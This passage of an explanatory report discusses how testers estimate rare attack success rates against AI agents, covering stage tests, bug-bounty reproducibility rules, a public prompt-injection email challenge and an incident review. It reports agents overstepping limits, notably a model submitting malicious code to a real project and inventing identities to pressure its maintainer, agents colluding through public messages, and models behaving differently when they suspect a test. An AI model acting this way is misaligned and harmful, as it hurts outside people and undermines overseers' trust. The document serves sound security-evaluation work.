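Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), also studied populations of inputs. It estimated how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice for the next word. Only the input is random, because the model always makes the same choice for the same text. Importance sampling over inputs was more accurate on average than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling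 often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero.

Testers can estimate a rare success rate with fewer runs by using a sequence of easier targets. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method runs a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and makes small changes to them to find other prompts whose answers are at least as extreme. If a tenth of prompts pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The method requires only prompts and answers, and it produced estimates from as few as 200 runs on models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

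Those estimates apply to prompts that the method assembles from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates don't measure how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, such as the length of an answer. Whether an agent mails a private file is a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't provide such a score.

### Testing a multi-step attack in stages

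When an attack has several steps, the tester can measure each step's success rate separately and multiply the rates. The planted web page described earlier has three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Measuring p to within 10% takes about 100,000 complete runs, but testing the steps separately takes only about 2,700 tests of each step, or 8,100 in total, and each test covers only part of a run.

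To test a later step, the tester starts the agent in a state where it has already completed the earlier ones. A state the tester invents may be unrealistic. For example, an agent that opened a page because its task required it may be more likely to follow the instructions there than an agent that the tester placed on the page. It is safer to save the agent's state whenever it completes a step in a real run, then start several new continuations from that state. Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, is based on this idea. The tester should save many states for each step, because continuations from a single state cover only one way of reaching it.

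Saved states also make it much easier to reproduce a reported attack. If the tester returns to the last completed step after each failure, 61 attempts at single steps give a 95% chance of a complete success, compared with 2,995 complete runs. This assumes that every saved state has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next step. The target model wrote every word of the resulting continuous record, which shows that the attack can work. However, the tester can't report a rate of one in 61, because most of the saving comes from not repeating the earlier steps.

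Stage tests can also give a much lower upper bound when every test fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published evaluation in which two Gemini models each attempted a four-step task. Each model failed all ten attempts at each step, for a total of 40 failures. To find the upper bound at 97.5% confidence, suppose that every step has the same success rate s. The chance of 40 failures is then (1 − s)^40, which equals 2.5% when s = 8.8%. The chance of completing all four steps in a row is therefore at most

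0.088^4 ≈ 0.00006.

Forty failed runs of the complete task would only lower the upper bound on its success rate to 8.8%. Testing the stages separately gives an upper bound almost 1,500 times smaller, but only because the calculation assumes that the stages' success rates can be multiplied.

As described earlier, the limit for a longer series of attempts depends on whether a failure erases progress. If it does, the agent needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts at single steps, such a sequence can begin in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

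(B − 3) × 0.00006.

The estimated chance of four successes in a row stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of that is 0.8% in 10 attempts and passes 1% at the eleventh.

Both limits hold only if the agent never has a better chance at a step than it had in the tests, whatever happened earlier. The tests can't check this. A real run may reach a step in a more favourable state than the one the tester prepared, or the agent may find a route that skips a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates from stage tests were lower than agents' actual success rates on complete tasks. A shared hidden condition, as in the two-step example earlier, would also make the calculation invalid.

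### Access, assumptions and scope

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The target model's weights | The altered model often produces every common kind of success | One fixed attack |
| Copying partial answers | Control over generation; internal activations in the tested version | There are enough promising beginnings to copy | One fixed attack |
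| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Ability to continue a partial answer; a numerical score | Small changes can lead from one kind of success to another | One fixed prompt |
| SABER | Prompts and answers | Success rates across requests follow a beta distribution | A collection of requests |
| Extreme-value forecasting | An estimated success rate for each request | Future requests resemble the sample, and the highest scores follow a straight line | A population of requests |
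| Successive levels of severity | Prompts and answers; a score that rises gradually | The constructed prompts are relevant to the question | A population of constructed prompts |
| Stage tests | Ability to start the agent partway through a task | The starting states match those in real runs | One attack with known steps |

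## Bug bounties, public challenges and incident reviews: what happens to low-rate attacks

When Google staff try a reported input and nothing happens, they can't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour "just happens about once every hundred times" (Brown and Jaycox, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, December 2024). Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs with no success.

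Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the bounty's first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Google sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can answer the same input differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model's training. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google would look for ways to collect the metadata needed to reproduce reported behaviour while protecting users' privacy.

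Metadata can show staff that they are testing the wrong model or have left out part of the conversation. But if an attack works once in a hundred runs under identical conditions, staff can reproduce it only by running it more times.

### Google's programme since 2024

In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty programme, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the new programme has clearer rules on scope and reward amounts. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. A single panel now reviews all the reports and pays the highest reward that applies.

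Jailbreaks remain outside the programme. Google asks users to report harmful content through the product itself, and *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that these reports should include the model, the context and other metadata. Google's staff lacked this kind of information in 2024, though here it concerns problems for which Google pays no bounty. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's 2026 conference poster, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, adds that Google has learned how to structure the programme so that product teams get information they can act on.

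These changes make it clearer which attacks Google pays for, but they don't help staff tell a mistaken report from a rare success. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* linked rewards to probability, offering up to $13,337 for a high-impact attack if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google assessed probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and by how likely the victim was to notice. A prompt injection that needed no special access and left no visible trace could therefore have counted as highly probable, even if it worked only once in a thousand runs.

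### OpenAI's 50% rule and other programmes

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injections which hijack a user's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

The announcement doesn't specify a number of runs. If a reviewer made ten and required at least five successes, the chance of passing would be:

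| Per-run success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 1 in 41 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4 trillion (2.5 × 10^−13) |

A one-in-a-thousand attack has practically no chance of passing the check. The check is also unreliable near the threshold, because an attack that works half the time fails it 38% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time often passes. With 100 runs and a requirement of 50 successes, the 40% attack would pass only 2.7% of the time.

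The 50% rule applies only to hijacks. For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI requires plausible and material harm but sets no minimum rate. It excludes jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private campaigns on particular kinds, such as jailbreaks that elicit biological information. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

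Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product but doesn't say how often the attack must succeed. After each update, a reporter with a one-in-a-thousand attack could have to plan for another 3,000 runs to show that it still works. Microsoft also asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack succeeded. Incomplete reports earn a tenth of the usual amount, so one describing a critical code-injection flaw pays $3,000 instead of $30,000.

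GitHub lists prompt injections among its ineligible submissions and says it already knows of the techniques. For its coding agent, it asks reporters to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that the agent's changes took effect without the required review. A single well-documented run could show either, however often the attack succeeds.

Security specialists already have a way to describe software flaws that take many attempts to exploit. Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of flaws, has a field called Attack Requirements. An assessor sets it to "Present" if, for example, the attacker has to win a race condition, which means getting one operation to happen at the right moment relative to another. The CVSS definition states that the attacker may have to try several times, but CVSS has no field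 for the number of attempts. In 2024, the security company Qualys reported such a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to servers, and the developers released a fix. Winning the race took about 10,000 attempts on average, which an attacker could make automatically within hours.

### Arguments for and against a minimum rate

The main argument for a minimum is cost. Testing each of Google's first 140 reports 3,000 times would have taken 420,000 runs. At one cent per run, that would cost $4,200. At the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex agent run, it would cost $2.1 million to $6.3 million, while testing each report only ten times would cost $7,000 to $21,000 in total. If five out of six reports continued to lead to no change, most of the money would be spent on those reports.

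Reviewers' time is limited too. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026) calls the stop temporary and adds that Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that didn't exist. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy* describes another Google programme that responded similarly and now emphasises concise, reproducible reports. These programmes deal mainly with ordinary software, where a reviewer can often check a report with one test. If a bounty accepted one-in-a-thousand attacks without further evidence, anyone could submit an invented one, and the reviewer would need thousands of runs to reject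 it.

A minimum success rate also selects for problems that developers can fix and check. If an attack works half the time, ten failed attempts in a row after a fix are convincing evidence that the fix worked, because they would occur only about 0.1% of the time if nothing had changed. A fix for a one-in-a-thousand attack can't be checked this quickly, and blocking a single text that rarely works may achieve almost nothing.

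The argument against a minimum success rate is that harm also depends on how many agents an attack reaches. A 50% minimum would accept an attack that works half the time and reaches 1,000 agents, succeeding about 500 times. It would reject a more harmful attack that works once in a thousand tries but reaches 10 million agents, succeeding about 10,000 times.

Retries further weaken the case for a minimum success rate. If each email has a 0.001 probability of success, an attacker who can send 693 emails to the same agent has a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes. This attack would meet a 50% requirement if success were measured per campaign instead of per email. OpenAI probably counts individual attempts, because its wording refers to attacker text that "reliably" hijacks an agent.

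A threshold also gives reporters a reason to submit only their best results. Someone whose attack works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of at least five successes in any batch of ten runs. If they run ten batches, they have an 80% chance of getting at least one that appears to meet the 50% rule. A reviewer who sees only that batch would overestimate the attack's success rate.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer can verify a success without reproducing it. If Microsoft's logs contain the conversation identified in a report, staff may be able to confirm what the model wrote without any new runs, but they can't confirm it from an outsider's screenshot.

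A developer can therefore reasonably require a minimum success rate for routine payments, but shouldn't discard reports just because they fall below it. The developer can confirm a rare success from the logs, store the input, and run it more times if similar reports arrive or the possible damage is severe. If the report is discarded, a later update could raise the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 5% without anyone noticing.

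### More than 6,000 emails and no leak

Public challenges test a system with far more attackers than a developer could hire, but their totals are easy to misread. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes hackmyclaw, a challenge in which anyone could email an assistant named Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A few lines of instructions told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere because of something in an email.

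More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secrets never leaked. Some senders posed as administrators or claimed that an emergency required the file.

Even if all 6,000 emails had been independent runs of the same attack, the rule of three would give an upper confidence bound of 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. The challenge therefore doesn't rule out an agent that would leak its secrets about 500 times in a million such emails.

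But the emails differed. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. The bound of one in 2,000 therefore applies at best to the average email, and the most effective one could succeed far more often. If four of the emails each had a 50% chance of success, all four would still fail 6% of the time. If a text was sent only once, its failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

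The runs weren't independent either. At first, Fiu processed emails in batches. When the first few in a batch were obvious attacks, it was more likely to treat the rest as attacks too, so a good attack could fail because of the emails before it. Irarrázaval then changed the setup to give each email a fresh context. If batching left half of the 6,000 emails with no chance of success, the other 3,000 would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the success rate.

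After about 500 emails, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An ordinary user's assistant would have no such warning. If only the first 500 emails tested an agent without that warning, the upper bound on the attack success rate against such an agent would be 0.6%, or about one in 170, even if those 500 runs were independent.

The attackers got little feedback because Fiu had instructions not to reply to emails, although it was able to. Replying to every email would have cost too much. Irarrázaval considers an attack with 20 exchanges more dangerous than 20 separate attempts and would let Fiu answer every email if money were no limit. The challenge cost more than $500 in model usage, or about eight cents per email. At that price, sending one promising email 3,000 times would cost about $250 and reveal much more about that email, but it would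 leave the others untested.

Attackers do better when they can see the responses and adapt. In a 2025 competition organised by Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. That rate combines people's first guesses with attacks they had refined over many attempts, so it isn't the success rate of any one attack text.

In the tests described earlier, where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, most attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Nothing leaked in hackmyclaw, which is good evidence that unsophisticated emails rarely worked against that setup, but we can learn little from it about how the same model would behave with other tools or against attackers who adapt.

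### Rerunning an incident first seen once

Incident reviewers often start with one bad run and have to find out whether it would happen again. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents on simulated computer networks, where each had to find a protected piece of data. The testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

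UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Estimating how often this would happen raises the same statistical problem as estimating the success rate of a rare prompt injection, although this was not a prompt injection because nobody had planted instructions for the agent.

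Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate would be 10% to 36%. For the most serious sequence, seen in one run, it would be 0.06% to 12%, or about one in 1,700 to one in eight.

The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. So the nine runs aren't nine separate pieces of evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves when it works alone on a properly configured task.

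In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, to find out why the attack happened. They summarised the run up to that point, as agent software often does when a run becomes too long. They then had a model continue from the summary, while another model made up the tool responses so that nothing reached the real internet.

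The researchers also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Across ten models, 42% of the 2,250 replays continued the attack or prepared for it.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, so the 95% interval for its rate starts at 86%. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few replays, that rate is known only roughly, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 31%.

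These high rates show that the last step was not a fluke, and they are consistent with the single occurrence in 43 runs. The replays start after the agent has found its target and written the code, so they measure how often it continues from there, not how often the whole incident would recur. As in the stage tests described earlier, the chance of continuing is only one factor in the rate from a fresh start. If only one run in 43 gets that far, the complete sequence happens in at most about 2% of runs, even if the agent always continues.

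A reassuring result from a single run can also be a fluke. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. A reviewer who had only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

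Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour went beyond this incident. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a security challenge, and the researchers ran each model two to five times per scenario. They counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
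|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 comes from one attempt in 300 runs, which is no evidence that it is worse than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, but its average rate across these scenarios could still be 1%. The difference between Mythos 5 and the later Claude models is far too large to be due to chance.

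The result may still not reflect how the models would behave outside a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the later Claude models did so much more often. The later models may have behaved better because they noticed the test, much as Fiu became suspicious when thousands of strangers wrote to it. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning correctly stated in 89% of runs that the tool responses were fabricated.

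In Anthropic's own simulation of a security challenge with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate for Mythos 5.1 is roughly a hundred times its rate in AISI's scenarios. The two tests used different tasks and counted different actions, so neither figure is the model's general rate.

Developers can also look for rare failures in past runs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and later discovered a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, but no others as severe. A rate for this kind of failure should include only runs in which the agent had the opportunity to commit it. The first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts,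 about 2%, for signs of internet access, so seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, isn't a useful success rate.

### What a low-rate report should contain

The recipient's first few runs will probably all fail, so the report needs to include enough information for the recipient to check the original success and decide how many more runs to make.

| Include | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact input and starting state, including files, web pages and earlier messages | A small change in wording can change the success rate by orders of magnitude |
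| The number of successes and the total number of runs | Without the failures, nobody can calculate a rate or an interval |
| The rule for when to stop | Stopping at a success makes the rate look too high |
| The model version, settings, agent software and date of each run | The system may have changed since the attack worked |
| Full logs and conversation IDs for every success and some of the failures | The developer may be able to verify a success without reproducing it |
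| The judge, its instructions and any human checks | Most recorded successes may be false |
| The search history, with the number of texts and runs tried | A text chosen for its early success will usually look weaker in new runs |

For the agent that mails a private file to a stranger, a reporter might explain that they tried 60 wordings across 4,000 runs and kept one that had worked twice. They then decided on 6,000 new runs of that wording, completed them all between 2 and 4 November 2026 from a clean starting state, and counted seven successes. In each success, the random string they had placed in the file for that run arrived in their test mailbox.

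The developer can calculate a success rate of about 0.12% from the new runs, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.24%. At the low end of that interval, the developer would need about 6,400 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If all of them fail, the system has probably changed or the developer hasn't recreated the reported conditions. The developer can then use the dates, settings and logs to decide what to check first.
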